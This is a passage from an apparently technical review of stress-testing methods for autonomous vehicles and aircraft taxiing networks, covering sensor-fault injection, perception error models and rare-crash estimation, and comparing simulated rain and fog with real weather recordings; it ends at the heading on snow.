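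### The gaps between the dashes

The images show that the search darkened the lines along the edges of the taxiway until they were hard to make out, which suggests that the network relies on them. The search also steered the aircraft across the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. Marabou could change the rudder command much more in the images from that gap than in earlier ones.

Julian and colleagues suspected that the network was easier to mislead in the gaps between centreline dashes, so they replayed the attack from different starting points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the taxiway's edge only in the runs where it crossed the centreline at a gap. The pixel changes were artificial, but the attack depended on these gaps, which real taxiways also have.

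Engineers could test this without a verifier by running the simulator over worn edge lines or a stretch with missing dashes and checking whether the network's estimates get worse. Julian and colleagues did not do this, and they list skid marks, puddles and tests with a real aircraft as future work. The gaps alone do not seem enough to cause a failure, since none of the 400 ordinary runs came near the edge.

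### Weather as a setting

Closed-loop searches on road vehicles have mostly used methods other than AST. Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022), in *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification*, searched for dangerous pedestrian crossings in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network chose five settings before each run: the car's starting position, the pedestrian's starting position, speed and acceleration, and one of ten weather presets such as "Wet Sunset". The settings stayed fixed during the run, so the search could not start a burst of rain at the worst moment.

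The network was trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. A collision earned a reward of 0.25. A run could earn up to 0.01 for the time the car spent closer to the pedestrian than a formal safe distance, and another 0.01 for ending close to them. The reward did not include probability, so the search was for any failure (falsification) rather than the most likely one, although the pedestrian's walking speeds came from a realistic distribution.

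The system under test was the emergency braking function that comes with CARLA. Karunakaran and colleagues describe no camera or lidar detector. An earlier paper, *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique* (Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot, 2020), describes a similar system from the simulator that detects objects up to 10 m away, and states that the experiment leaves out uncertainty in the car's sensor measurements. Based on this description, rain could not make the car fail to detect a pedestrian.

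The collision that the search settled on in 2022 has the same weather preset as the safe run printed beside it. The runs differ in the car's starting position and in the pedestrian, who walks at 1.24 m/s in the collision and 1.81 m/s in the safe run. The faster pedestrian reaches the middle of the road early enough for the system to detect them. Karunakaran and colleagues attribute the crash to the short field of view.

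A 10 m range is a severe limit in any weather. The invented car in the van example could stop within 10 m only if it were travelling at about 33 km/h or less. The short range is a functional insufficiency in ISO's sense, but a tester could find it by reading the specification.

The 2020 experiment used the same five settings and ranges as the 2022 one, and the critical cases have the same values for the car and the pedestrian, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In 2020, Karunakaran and colleagues wrote that the car slowed down after seeing the pedestrian and then accelerated again into the collision, but in 2022 they wrote that the car was unaware of the pedestrian throughout. If this is the same collision, the first account implies a fault in the decision to resume driving and the second implies a fault in detection, which would need different repairs.

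Both papers report few collision figures. The 2022 paper plots 14 of its runs, three of which ended in a collision, but the team picked those runs for display, so they don't indicate the collision rate.

Neither paper ran a random search for comparison. The 2020 paper claims an advantage over random search because its search settled on a result after about 2,000 runs, while trying every combination would take 248,832. That figure is the average number of values per setting, 12, raised to the fifth power, but multiplying the actual numbers of values (10, 10, 25, 4 and 10) gives 100,000. If weather has no effect, only 10,000 combinations matter. The search used 4,000 runs, and that many random draws would have a 95% chance of finding a collision if only one combination in about 1,300 caused one. The search may still be more efficient, particularly with more settings, since the 2020 paper reports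 that it settled about as quickly with seven as with five, but nobody has shown that it was needed here.

### Driving networks in CARLA

Other reinforcement-learning tests in CARLA have a real perception network in the loop. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) tested TransFuser, a network that combines camera images and lidar to plan the car's path. TransFuser was the highest-ranked publicly available system on CARLA's leaderboard for cars that drive by their sensors. The tests used a straight road, a left turn and a right turn, and began in sunny weather on dry roads. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) replicated that study on the same network, after first confirming that TransFuser drove all three roads without a violation when there were no disturbances.

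These tests change the simulated world, such as the traffic, and the simulator generates the sensor data. The tester cannot directly control the lidar points or pixels, but changing the scene affects camera and lidar together. A step-by-step search might produce implausible jumps in rain rate, which using recorded weather could prevent. *DeepQTest* (2023) uses real-world weather data in reinforcement-learning tests of driving systems.

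Computing time is the main obstacle. One run with TransFuser took five minutes on average, so a search with PAST's budget of 2,000 runs would take about a week per scene, compared with 90 minutes on recorded data.

### Camera and lidar faults in Apollo

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* comes closest to a search over sensor disturbances on a complete car. It describes FADE, a program that tests Baidu's driving software, Apollo, by altering the sensor data while Apollo drives in a simulator. Apollo processes camera images and lidar scans in separate networks and then merges the results.

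FADE models 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults. They include damage, such as a cracked lens or a lidar knocked out of position, and contamination, such as raindrops, snow or dust on the lens, or rain, snow, mist and mud on the lidar's cover. The rain models described earlier cannot simulate a dirty cover. FADE does not simulate rain in the air between the car and other vehicles, except in a comparison with an older set of corruptions. Its raindrop model draws streaks of random length, angle and transparency across the image.

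FADE usually applies faults to one sensor at a time, because the team considers simultaneous faults rare unless they have a common cause. When faults share a cause, FADE applies them together. For example, a strong light overexposes the camera and disturbs the lidar.

For each fault, the team generated 100 traffic scenarios with various roads, vehicles and pedestrians. FADE first runs a scenario without the fault and continues only if Apollo drives without a violation. It then tries four random settings of the fault, such as different numbers of raindrops, and improves them with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm combines the best settings and changes some of their values at random. The best settings are those that most reduce the time left before a collision and push the car furthest from its fault-free path. The search ends when the best four stay the same for three generations.

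Comparing each run with a fault-free one excludes accidents that would have happened anyway. The comparison still does not quite identify perception-induced collisions, because the fault-free run uses Apollo's normal perception, which makes its own errors, instead of perfect perception.

FADE counts four kinds of safety violation: colliding, getting in the way of other road users, speeding or running a red light, and failing to reach the destination. The paper does not report collisions separately. The averages below come from ten repetitions and appear to be counts out of 100 scenarios.

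| Fault | Sensor | Average violations |
|---|---|---|
| Mist on the lens | camera | 0.2 |
| Ice on the lens | camera | 2.7 |
| Raindrops on the lens | camera | 10.2 |
| Snow on the lens | camera | 22.6 |
| Overexposure | camera | 28.1 |
| Broken lens | camera | 34.2 |
| Lost laser beams | lidar | 60.8 |
| Strong light | lidar | 65.7 |
| Rain, snow or mud on the cover | lidar | 85.8 |
| Lidar tilted | lidar | 95.0 |

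Apollo tolerated most mild camera faults but hardly any lidar faults. Tilting the camera caused 0.6 violations, while tilting the lidar caused 95. The team attributes the difference to how Apollo uses the sensors. It takes distances directly from the lidar, so a lidar error shifts the perceived position of every obstacle, whereas the camera mainly helps to identify objects.

A shift in white balance, as can happen at sunset, caused violations in two situations. When the image turned reddish, Apollo mistook a green light for red and stopped, which held up traffic. When the image turned yellowish, Apollo mistook a yellow light for green and drove through. Closed-loop simulation helps here because it shows how the car behaves after each error. A detection score would have recorded both as a misread light, although the second is much more dangerous.

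The rain and fog results are harder to interpret. Rain on the lens and the lidar together caused 38.7 violations, fewer than half as many as contamination of the lidar's cover alone. That contamination also includes mud and snow, which may explain the difference. In the older set of corruptions, fog affecting both sensors caused 0.3 violations and rain 25.8. Dense fog weakens lidar echoes far more than rain does, so the simulated fog was probably thin, or the model left out much of its effect on the lidar. The team acknowledges that the range of settings it allows for each fault may affect how hard it is to find a violation.

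The main difference from AST is that FADE assigns no probabilities, so nothing stops the search from going to the most extreme setting allowed. For many faults, a tester could guess that setting and try it directly. Losing more laser beams, for example, is usually worse than losing fewer. A figure such as 85.8 then shows what happens at or near the severe end of the range, not how often dirt on a lidar causes trouble.

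The team compared FADE's genetic algorithm with random settings on the same scenarios, with the same number of settings. FADE found more violations for both sensors, and more types of camera fault that caused them. Random testing found every lidar fault that could cause a violation, but fewer violations for each. The search therefore helped mainly with the camera, where Apollo failed less easily.

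The team also repeated some of the simulated violations on a small automated vehicle running Apollo 6.0. They covered part of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted or moved the lidar, and shone a bright torch at the sensors. Cardboard boxes stood in for other road users.

| Fault | Share of simulated violations that recurred |
|---|---|
| Covered lens | 60% |
| Confetti on the lens | 62% |
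| Lidar moved | 80% |
| Lidar tilted | 82% |
| Strong light on both sensors | 92% |

The lidar figures are encouraging, but about four in ten of the camera violations did not recur. The team chose faults that had caused many violations in simulation and would not damage the equipment. Rain and snow were not among them, so the experiment does not test the weather results.

### A driving model that explains itself

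Newer driving systems often replace separate modules with a single large network. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested one of these, Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model with ten billion parameters. It takes images from several cameras and produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds and a short explanation, such as that it is slowing down because the car ahead is braking.

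Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran an open-loop test on 1,996 recorded clips, without a search or lidar. They applied eight fixed disturbances to the images: four levels of pixel noise, darker and brighter images, and light and heavy fog. They note that collision rates cannot be derived from such a test.

On clean images, the predicted path was on average 2.00 m from the one the car had actually taken. Heavy fog, with a visibility of about 100 m, raised this to 2.09 m, and the strongest noise raised it to 2.30 m. Although these differences are small, the explanation changed in 34% of clips under heavy fog and 53% under the strongest noise. In a typical case, the model's explanation changed from keeping its distance from the car ahead to driving on because nothing needed attention, and both versions were worded with equal confidence.

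The path deviated from the one predicted on clean images by an average of 21.8 m when the explanation changed, compared with 4.1 m when it stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also report that the strongest noise caused a deviation of more than 5 m in 71% of clips, which they describe as enough to carry a car across several lanes at motorway speed.

That description seems to misread the measure. The deviation is the length of the whole difference between two paths of 64 points each, so it combines the differences at all the points. It cannot be the average distance between the paths, because it averages about 10 m across all the disturbances, and two paths that are each about 2 m from the recorded one cannot be 10 m apart on average. A deviation of 5 m corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.6 m per point. If the gap grows steadily, the car would be about 1 m off after 6.4 seconds,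 which is well under half a lane in many cases. The average deviation of 21.8 m would put it nearly 5 m off at the end, which is serious for a car in traffic.

The car might not get there in a closed loop, because the model would predict a new path long before the 6.4 seconds were over. Each new path might correct the error or add to it, as the aircraft's controller did. Priyadershi and Frtunikj name a closed-loop test in a simulator such as CARLA as the next step. A search would be slow, because each prediction takes 8 to 15 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. With two predictions per simulated second, one run of a 20-second scene would take five to ten minutes, and 2,000 runs would take one to two weeks.

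## Searches that alter the detector's output until the vehicle collides

Simulating a camera or lidar and then running a large neural network on its data takes up much of the time in a closed-loop search. Some testers skip both steps. Their search takes the simulator's list of the true positions of cars and pedestrians, alters it, for example by deleting or moving an object, and passes the result to the planner. The vehicle still reacts to the altered list, so a run can end in a collision.

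### A pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) used this shortcut to bring AST from aircraft to cars. A simulated car approaches a crossing at 11 m/s while one or two pedestrians walk into the road at about 1.4 m/s. The car receives noisy measurements of each pedestrian's position and velocity, which a simple tracker smooths. It has no camera, lidar or detector. At every step the search sets six numbers for each pedestrian: two for acceleration, two for the error in measured position and two for the error in measured velocity.

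The system under test is a standard car-following rule modified to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead. It ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb. Koren and colleagues compared MCTS over random seeds with a trained neural network, and both found collisions in all three scenarios. Rewards closer to zero mean smaller disturbances.

| Pedestrians' starting points | MCTS: steps | MCTS: reward | MCTS: reward without sensor noise | Network: steps | Network: reward |
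|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| one, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| two, on opposite sides | 1,610 million | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

Koren and colleagues report that the network needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that MCTS needed, but this is true only of the first and third scenarios. In the second, it needed 43%. Each MCTS figure is the average over 100 runs, multiplied by 100 to represent the effort needed for a reliable result. A single MCTS run reached a collision in the second scenario after about 18,500 steps, far fewer than the network used.

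The network found collisions with smaller disturbances than MCTS did. Much of MCTS's lower score comes from sensor noise, which it could not set to zero because every random seed produces some.

At each step, the reward subtracts a penalty of log(1 + M) instead of adding the usual log-likelihood, where M measures how far the disturbance lies from the average, in standard deviations. One step with M = 10 has a penalty of 2.4, while ten steps with M = 1 have a total penalty of 6.9. Under the normal distribution that the team assumed, however, the ten small disturbances are more likely, with a log-likelihood of −5 compared with −50 for the single large one, leaving out a constant that is the same for both. The reward therefore favours a few strong disturbances over many mild ones, and the best-scoring collision may not be the most likely.

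The network hardly used the sensor noise and caused the collisions by steering the pedestrians. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian in the first and third scenarios and the car in the second, where the car reacts only once someone is in the road. The second collision needed almost no disturbance, and they suggest making the car look beyond the kerb. It was not a perception-induced collision, because better measurements would not have prevented it.

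### Models of a detector's mistakes

Small random errors in position don't represent a real detector well, because a real detector may miss a pedestrian completely, and does so more often when the pedestrian is far away or behind a parked car. A perception error model is meant to reproduce these patterns by predicting the detector's output from facts about the scene, such as an object's distance, type and visibility. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes such models as a promising way to make simulations more realistic at low cost, because they combine sensor and software in one module and need no precise sensor model.

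Innes and Ramamoorthy argue in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) that a braking test does not need realistic images if the simulated detector is accurate in the same situations as the real one. Simulated images differ visibly from real ones, so failures on them may not correspond to failures on the road. Rendering and processing images would also make simulation take about ten times as much computation.

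Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used hand-made error models to find out which errors matter. They bypassed Apollo's perception modules and gave it the simulator's object list with errors added. In one test, Apollo followed another car to a red light while the model made that car disappear and reappear. A two-state Markov chain determined whether the car was detected or missed in each frame, with the chance of a change depending only on the current state. The team could therefore vary the share of frames with a detection separately from the length of the gaps.

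Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only up to about 75%. The length of the gaps mattered much more, and Apollo could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if each gap was short.

When a pedestrian crossed the road, the model detected them in every frame but sometimes made the tracker treat them as a new object. As the chance of this approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed or predict their path, and it did not brake. Apollo easily handled brief, frequent interruptions when following another car, which was already in its path, but they were dangerous when it had to predict that someone would enter its path. Errors in the pedestrian's position had little effect. With a pedestrian standing in the road, Apollo failed even when perception was perfect, so a tester who ran only the disturbed version would have wrongly blamed perception.

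Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, replaced the hand-made model with one fitted to data. They ran Apollo's perception software on the 1,000 nuScenes scenes and compared its output with the human labels. They divided the car's surroundings into zones using 30-degree sectors and 10 m rings. For each combination of zone and visibility level, of which there were four, they estimated two parameters for the Markov chain and five for the errors in distance and direction. Where a zone had little data, the method relied on neighbouring zones.

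The fitted models supplied the perception errors in 500 simulated runs per scenario and sensor set. With camera-only errors, Apollo came within 1 m of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs and within 1 m of a slower car in 61.6%. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but got the pedestrian's position wrong. With errors from lidar alone or from the full set of sensors, Apollo did not come within 1 m in any run.

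None in 500 means the crash probability is probably below about 0.6%, so rare crashes could still occur. The model also has no weather variable, so it averages over the dry and wet scenes in nuScenes. Piazzoni and colleagues consider such a model valid only if the vehicle behaves as it would with the real perception system. For a model fitted to real recordings, proving this would require physical tests. Comparing the size and distribution of the errors is easier, but they regard it as a weaker check.

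### Estimating a very rare crash

Innes and Ramamoorthy combined an error model with a search for rare crashes. They began with YOLO-V3, a camera detector trained on KITTI images. They then trained a small neural network on 37,498 labelled obstacles to predict whether YOLO would detect each one from its type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion.

The small network had a ROC-AUC of 0.777, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen detected obstacle a higher probability of detection than a randomly chosen missed one 77.7% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and a simpler statistical model scored 0.688.

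This measure covers only the ranking, but the crash estimate multiplies the probabilities themselves. If the network estimates a 1% chance of a miss when the chance is actually 2%, its estimate for 20 misses in a row is too low by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million. Innes and Ramamoorthy say they assume accurate probabilities.

In the CARLA scenario, a car follows another at 70 km/h, starting 15 m behind, and the front car brakes abruptly. The rear car makes an emergency stop when the detector reports an obstacle within 10 m. A run lasts 100 steps of 0.05 seconds and counts as a crash if the measured distance falls below 2 m. The detector's output is the only random element.

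The car never crashed in 10,000 random runs, so Innes and Ramamoorthy used importance sampling, which simulates a detector that misses more often and then corrects the estimated crash probability. Suppose a crash requires 20 misses in a row, each with an independent probability of 0.01. The true crash probability is then 10⁻⁴⁰. If the simulated detector misses 97% of the time, about 54% of runs crash. Each crash is weighted by (0.01/0.97)²⁰, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁰, so the average over all runs is 10⁻⁴⁰.

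The correction works well only if the artificial detector fails in ways the real one might. A detector that misses half the time at every distance causes many crashes, but most include dozens of unnecessary misses while the cars are still far apart. These crashes have such small weights that a few unusual runs determine the estimate.

Innes and Ramamoorthy let a second small network set the detection probability from the distance between the cars. In each of ten stages, they simulated 100 runs and trained the network to produce more runs like the most dangerous ones, giving extra weight to those that were likely under the error model. The trained network set a detection probability close to the error model's at safe distances, and a lower one when the cars were close enough for a missed detection to cause a crash.

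| Sampling method | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of all detections missed | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Half of all detections missed | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned from earlier runs | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The last row leaves out about 1,100 earlier runs used to train the network, but the total is still far below 10,000 with them included. The estimate from the 50% detector rose about 18,000-fold when the number of runs rose tenfold, so it had clearly not converged.

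The learned estimate is uncertain, with a standard error over ten repetitions of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, three quarters of the estimate. A single repetition that contributed about four fifths of the total would produce an error of that size. Two variants that measure closeness to a crash differently gave 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the order of magnitude is fairly stable for this error model.

The error model does not produce false detections, so it cannot make the car brake for an object that isn't there. It also has no variable for weather, time of day or reflections from the road, although Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that these affect detectors.

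### Misses that last

In the Innes and Ramamoorthy model, once the positions of the cars are known, a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. They illustrate how rare crashes can be with a detector that is 99% accurate and processes 20 images per second. If a crash requires the detector to miss an obstacle for a full second, and each miss is independent, the probability of missing it in all 20 images is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

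If misses instead persist, a detector that misses the car in one frame might miss it again in the next with probability 0.9. The first miss still has probability 0.01, but each of the other 19 has probability 0.9, so the probability of all 20 misses is 0.01 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 1.4 × 10⁻³.

| Chance that a miss continues into the next frame | Average length of a gap | Probability of 20 misses in a row |
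|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.05 s | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 0.5 | 0.1 s | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.9 | 0.5 s | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.99 | 5 s | 8.3 × 10⁻³ |

The detector finds the car in 99% of frames in every row, so a tester cannot tell these cases apart by average detection rate. When persistence is 0.9, the crash would occur about once in 740 random runs, so a tester would not need a guided search to find it.

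Fog and drops on a lens cause lasting misses of this kind. Suppose that one emergency stop in a million happens in fog so thick that the detector never reports the car ahead. The crash probability would then be at least 10⁻⁶, which is 200 million times the estimate of Innes and Ramamoorthy. Their estimate applies to a detector whose misses are independent, so it is weak evidence of how often a car using YOLO would crash.

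Importance sampling does not require misses to be independent from frame to frame. A tester could give the error model the previous frame's result as an extra input, much as Piazzoni and colleagues did with their Markov chains, and the correction would still work. But the model would have to learn from recorded sequences, because separate images do not show how long a miss lasts. The labels that Piazzoni and colleagues used in 2023 are half a second apart, which is too far apart to show short misses.

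### Six kinds of error at one junction

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, also tested whether the duration of an error matters. They use "hallucination" for a false picture of the surroundings that the perception system passes on as real, including one with an object missing. Their simulated car has to cross a one-way street through gaps between five vehicles that have right of way and travel at up to 54 km/h. They ran a fixed grid of 200 combinations of error type, setting, probability and persistence, with about 50 runs of each, rather than using a search.

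The analysis covers 9,661 runs with the injection module on and 8,695 with it off, all with ordinary sensor noise. Injection multiplied the odds of a collision (runs with a collision divided by runs without) by 3.09. The published regression results imply collision rates of about 1.3% without injection and 3.9% with it. The rates in the table come from the same calculation.

| Error | Effect on the object list | Odds ratio | Collision rate |
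|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | one vehicle disappears | 5.20 | 6.3% |
| Blind region | all vehicles in a strip 40 to 60 degrees wide disappear | 4.92 | 6.0% |
| Angular drift | positions rotate by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 | 3.2% |
| Phantom | a false vehicle appears | 2.23 | 2.8% |
| Latency | data arrive 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 | 2.3% |
| Linear drift | distances change by a random factor | 1.46 (not significant) | 1.9% |

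Some of the averages combine very different effects. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, but 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating the positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by more than seven, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout of this junction and say their figures apply only to the tested scenario. The car used a simplified rule for choosing gaps, so a different planner could change the ranking.

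The comparison of durations is more informative. The program determined at random whether an error was present, in every cycle for intermittent errors and once at the start for permanent errors, which then lasted for the whole run. Both types had the same probabilities, from 1% to 50%, so on average errors were present about 18% of the time. Permanent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.86, and intermittent ones by 2.34. This supports the point about persistent misses, adding a second simulator and a different planner to the 2020 result from Apollo.

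The distance results are harder to believe. In runs without injection, the car kept an average minimum distance of 8.62 m from the nearest vehicle, and in the "permanent" runs this fell by 1.73 m. But about 82% of the "permanent" runs would have drawn no error. If those runs resembled the ones without injection, the remaining 18% would have had to come about 9.5 m closer on average, which is impossible when the starting average is 8.62 m. Something other than the injected errors must have differed between the two groups. The collision results do not have this problem, because error probabilities of 1% and 5% left the odds close to those without injection. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often errors were active.

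### Fog as a setting

In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026) used a guided search and named their perception errors after weather conditions. Their program, CREAD, has three cooperating agents. The first uses a large language model to vary a traffic scenario and choose a condition such as fog, rain or night. The second compares runs of the same scenario with and without perception errors. The third uses the results to decide which scenarios to vary next.

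The tests ran in HighwayEnv, a lightweight traffic simulator that has no cameras or lidar. The program turns each weather setting into errors in the car's perceived position, speed and place in the lane. Gu and colleagues compared the full program with a version whose agents did not share results and with the first agent alone, running each for 50 iterations.

| Version | Failures per 100 scenarios, motorway | Failures per 100 scenarios, roundabout |
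|---|---|---|
| Agents share results | 52 | 52 |
| Agents do not share results | 14 | 58 |
| First agent alone | 12 | 38 |

If each iteration tested one scenario, sharing results raised the number of failures on the motorway from 7 to 26 out of 50, a clear improvement. On the roundabout, the difference between 26 and 29 could easily be due to chance.

The failures include collisions, near misses, speeding, leaving the lane and "perception faults", which are large differences between the true and the perceived state. The program creates those differences itself, so counting them as failures partly measures the size of its own disturbances. The collision rate on the motorway was 13% for the full program and 2% for the version without sharing.

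Gu and colleagues call the study work in progress and describe the errors as a stand-in for degraded perception. They give no measurements that link the fog setting to the size of the errors. A failure under the fog setting shows that the fixed driving rule cannot handle certain errors in position and speed, whether or not fog would cause them.

### Fast runs, unknown causes

Skipping the sensor simulation saves a lot of time. Nascimento and colleagues ran all their simulations on an ordinary laptop. At the five minutes per run that TransFuser needed in CARLA, 18,356 runs would take about two months. The search space is also smaller, because the search varies whether a car is detected in each frame instead of what happens to thousands of lidar points.

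Searching over the detector's output shows the tester which errors are dangerous, but not what would cause them. In the invented example of the broken-down van, a tester could learn that the car crashes if its detector misses the van for 2.8 seconds, as the distance falls from 60 m to about 20 m. The tester could not learn whether rain alone can hide a van for that long, or whether it would take mud on the lidar or an unusual load on the van. The right repair may depend on the cause, since cleaning the sensor would not help a detector that was never trained on such loads.

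The 2020 paper by Piazzoni and colleagues defines a general error model that accounts for environmental conditions such as light and fog density, either as continuous variables or through a separate model for each condition. Fitting it would require labelled recordings from each kind of weather. A tester without enough of them could add simulated fog or rain to clear-weather recordings, run the detector on the result and count the misses. Any flaws in the simulated weather would then affect the error model.

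## Simulated weather compared with recordings of real weather

Developers of weather simulators offer three kinds of evidence that their rain, fog or snow is realistic. They show that a simulated scan resembles a real one, that a detector loses as much accuracy in simulated weather as in real weather, or that training on simulated weather makes a detector more accurate in real weather. The second kind matters most for stress testing, which uses the simulator to decide when the software fails. Few studies have compared these losses of accuracy, and those that have usually used different scenes for the simulated and real weather.

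### Rain on the Waymo dataset

Kilic and colleagues trained three lidar detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public collection of recorded drives, and tested them on clear scenes, real rainy scenes, and clear scenes with simulated rain. They compared LISA with two older simulators, the Goodin model for rain and the Bijelic model for fog. They adapted the fog model by giving it the extinction coefficient for rain.

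The scores below are mean average precision (mAP) for vehicles, out of 100. mAP rises when a detector finds more of the vehicles present and falls when it reports vehicles that do not exist.

| Detector | Clear | Real rain | Bijelic model | LISA | Goodin model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 58.4 | 40.0 | 50.8 | 28.9 | 10.6 |
| Part-A² | 64.1 | 48.5 | 58.8 | 31.8 | 11.9 |
| PV-RCNN | 63.9 | 42.2 | 57.4 | 35.4 | 11.7 |

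The SECOND detector lost 18.4 points in real rain and 29.5 points in rain simulated with LISA. Across the three detectors, the loss in LISA's simulated rain was 1.3 to 2.1 times the loss in real rain. The Bijelic model produced 30% to 41% of the real loss, and the Goodin model produced at least 2.4 times the real loss.

LISA was not clearly the closest of the three. For SECOND, LISA gave a score 11.1 points too low, and the Bijelic model gave one 10.8 points too high. The Bijelic model came closer for Part-A² and LISA for PV-RCNN. Part-A² beat PV-RCNN by six points in real rain, but PV-RCNN led by almost four in LISA's simulated rain, so a developer who used LISA to choose between them would have picked the worse one for these rainy scenes.

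### Why the rain comparison is loose

The simulated rain was added to the clear scenes, while the real rain was recorded on other streets with other traffic. Part of the 18.4 points that SECOND lost may therefore come from differences between the scenes.

Waymo's benchmark has an ordinary score and a stricter one that also counts the hardest objects, mostly those with five or fewer lidar points. In clear weather, the stricter score was 12% to 13% lower than the ordinary one. In real rain, it was only about 1% lower, although rain removes points and should leave more objects with few of them. Either the rainy scenes had few distant or half-hidden cars, or the annotators could not see such cars in the thinned scans and drew no boxes around them.

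Missing bounding boxes in real recordings would make real rain look milder than simulated rain. A simulated scan keeps the boxes from the clear recording, so a car that has lost all its points may still count as a missed detection. In real rain, an annotator would find nothing to label in the same scan, so the car would not be counted. Kilic and colleagues do not say whether they removed the boxes of cars with no points left.

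The rain rates in the real and simulated scenes may also differ. Kilic and colleagues do not give the rates in the real scenes. They drew the rate for each simulated scene from an exponential distribution with a parameter of 0.05, which most likely means an average of 20 mm/h. About 88% of the simulated scenes would then have more than 2.5 mm/h, the usual upper limit for light rain, and about 14% would have more than 40 mm/h. If most of the real scenes had light rain, even a perfect simulator would have overstated the loss in this test.

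Kilic and colleagues also show a clear-weather scan, with 35 mm/h rain added by LISA, beside a scan recorded in real rain. Both scans are sparse and lose distant points. But because the scenes differ, a reader cannot tell whether the simulation removed the right number of points from any particular car. They write that a rigorous comparison would need scans of the same objects in the same positions, with and without real rain, and that no public dataset had them in 2021.

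### Training on the wrong rain

Kilic and colleagues then retrained the detectors on simulated rain and tested them again on the real rainy scenes.

| Detector | Trained on clear scans | Trained with Bijelic model | Trained with LISA | Trained with Goodin model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 40.0 | 42.1 | 45.7 | 37.7 |
| Part-A² | 48.5 | 44.0 | 50.8 | 34.5 |
| PV-RCNN | 42.2 | 42.7 | 45.0 | 46.7 |

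LISA was the only simulator whose training data improved all three detectors, which Kilic and colleagues take as support for their physical approach. But PV-RCNN gained most, 4.5 points, from training on data from the Goodin model, which overstated the rain more than any other simulator. PV-RCNN trained on clear weather scored 11.7 in the Goodin model's rain, against 42.2 in real rain. The Goodin data was also by far the worst for Part-A², which lost 14 points.

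A likely explanation is that training with any simulator that deletes many points helps a detector recognise sparse cars, whether or not rain would have deleted those points. The retrained detector apparently found more cars but more often got their direction wrong, because a variant of the score that includes heading rose by only 2.1 points for PV-RCNN with the Goodin model and by 2.5 with LISA. A heading error also caused the false cut-in that Delecki and colleagues found.

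### Real fog

Hahner and colleagues tested their fog model on Seeing Through Fog, a dataset recorded in actual bad weather with the Velodyne lidar that the model simulates. They trained five detectors on 3,469 clear scenes, with and without simulated fog, and tested them on 786 scenes recorded in dense fog. The table gives average precision for cars of moderate difficulty.

| Detector | Clear weather | Dense fog, trained on clear scans | Dense fog, trained with Bijelic fog | Dense fog, trained with Hahner fog |
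|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.1 | 46.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| PointRCNN | 76.5 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| SECOND | 75.2 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 44.0 |
| Part-A² | 73.8 | 38.2 | 41.6 | 42.8 |
| PointPillars | 74.6 | 35.2 | 38.2 | 39.1 |

In dense fog, the simulated fog helped every detector, but by only 1.0 to 4.6 points, compared with the 31 to 39 points lost between clear weather and dense fog. The Bijelic model, which its developers built to reproduce measurements from a 30 m fog chamber, gave 43% to 76% of that gain, and better physics added about one point at most. In light fog, the simulated fog helped three detectors slightly and harmed two.

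These figures do not show how much accuracy a detector loses in the simulated fog, because the test scenes contained only real weather. A model could produce fog that is far too thin or too thick and still give a small gain when used for training.

Hahner and colleagues give more specific evidence that their simulated fog is realistic. In one real foggy scene, the road had a hill on its left and open space behind a guardrail on its right. Fog produced false points almost only on the open side, where no nearby object returned a stronger echo. When they added simulated fog to a clear recording with a similar layout, their model produced a similar half circle of false points, but the Bijelic model did not. This is better evidence than a general resemblance because the theory explains where the false points should be. The brightness of the simulated points is weaker evidence because the team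 had tuned it by hand.

The lidar can record both the strongest and the last echo of each pulse. Keeping only the points that appeared in both, which discards points that are probably fog, raised the scores on real scans in dense fog by just 0.2 to 0.6 points. False points may therefore lower the scores less than the loss of real points on the cars does, though some fog points probably survived the filter.

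### Real snow

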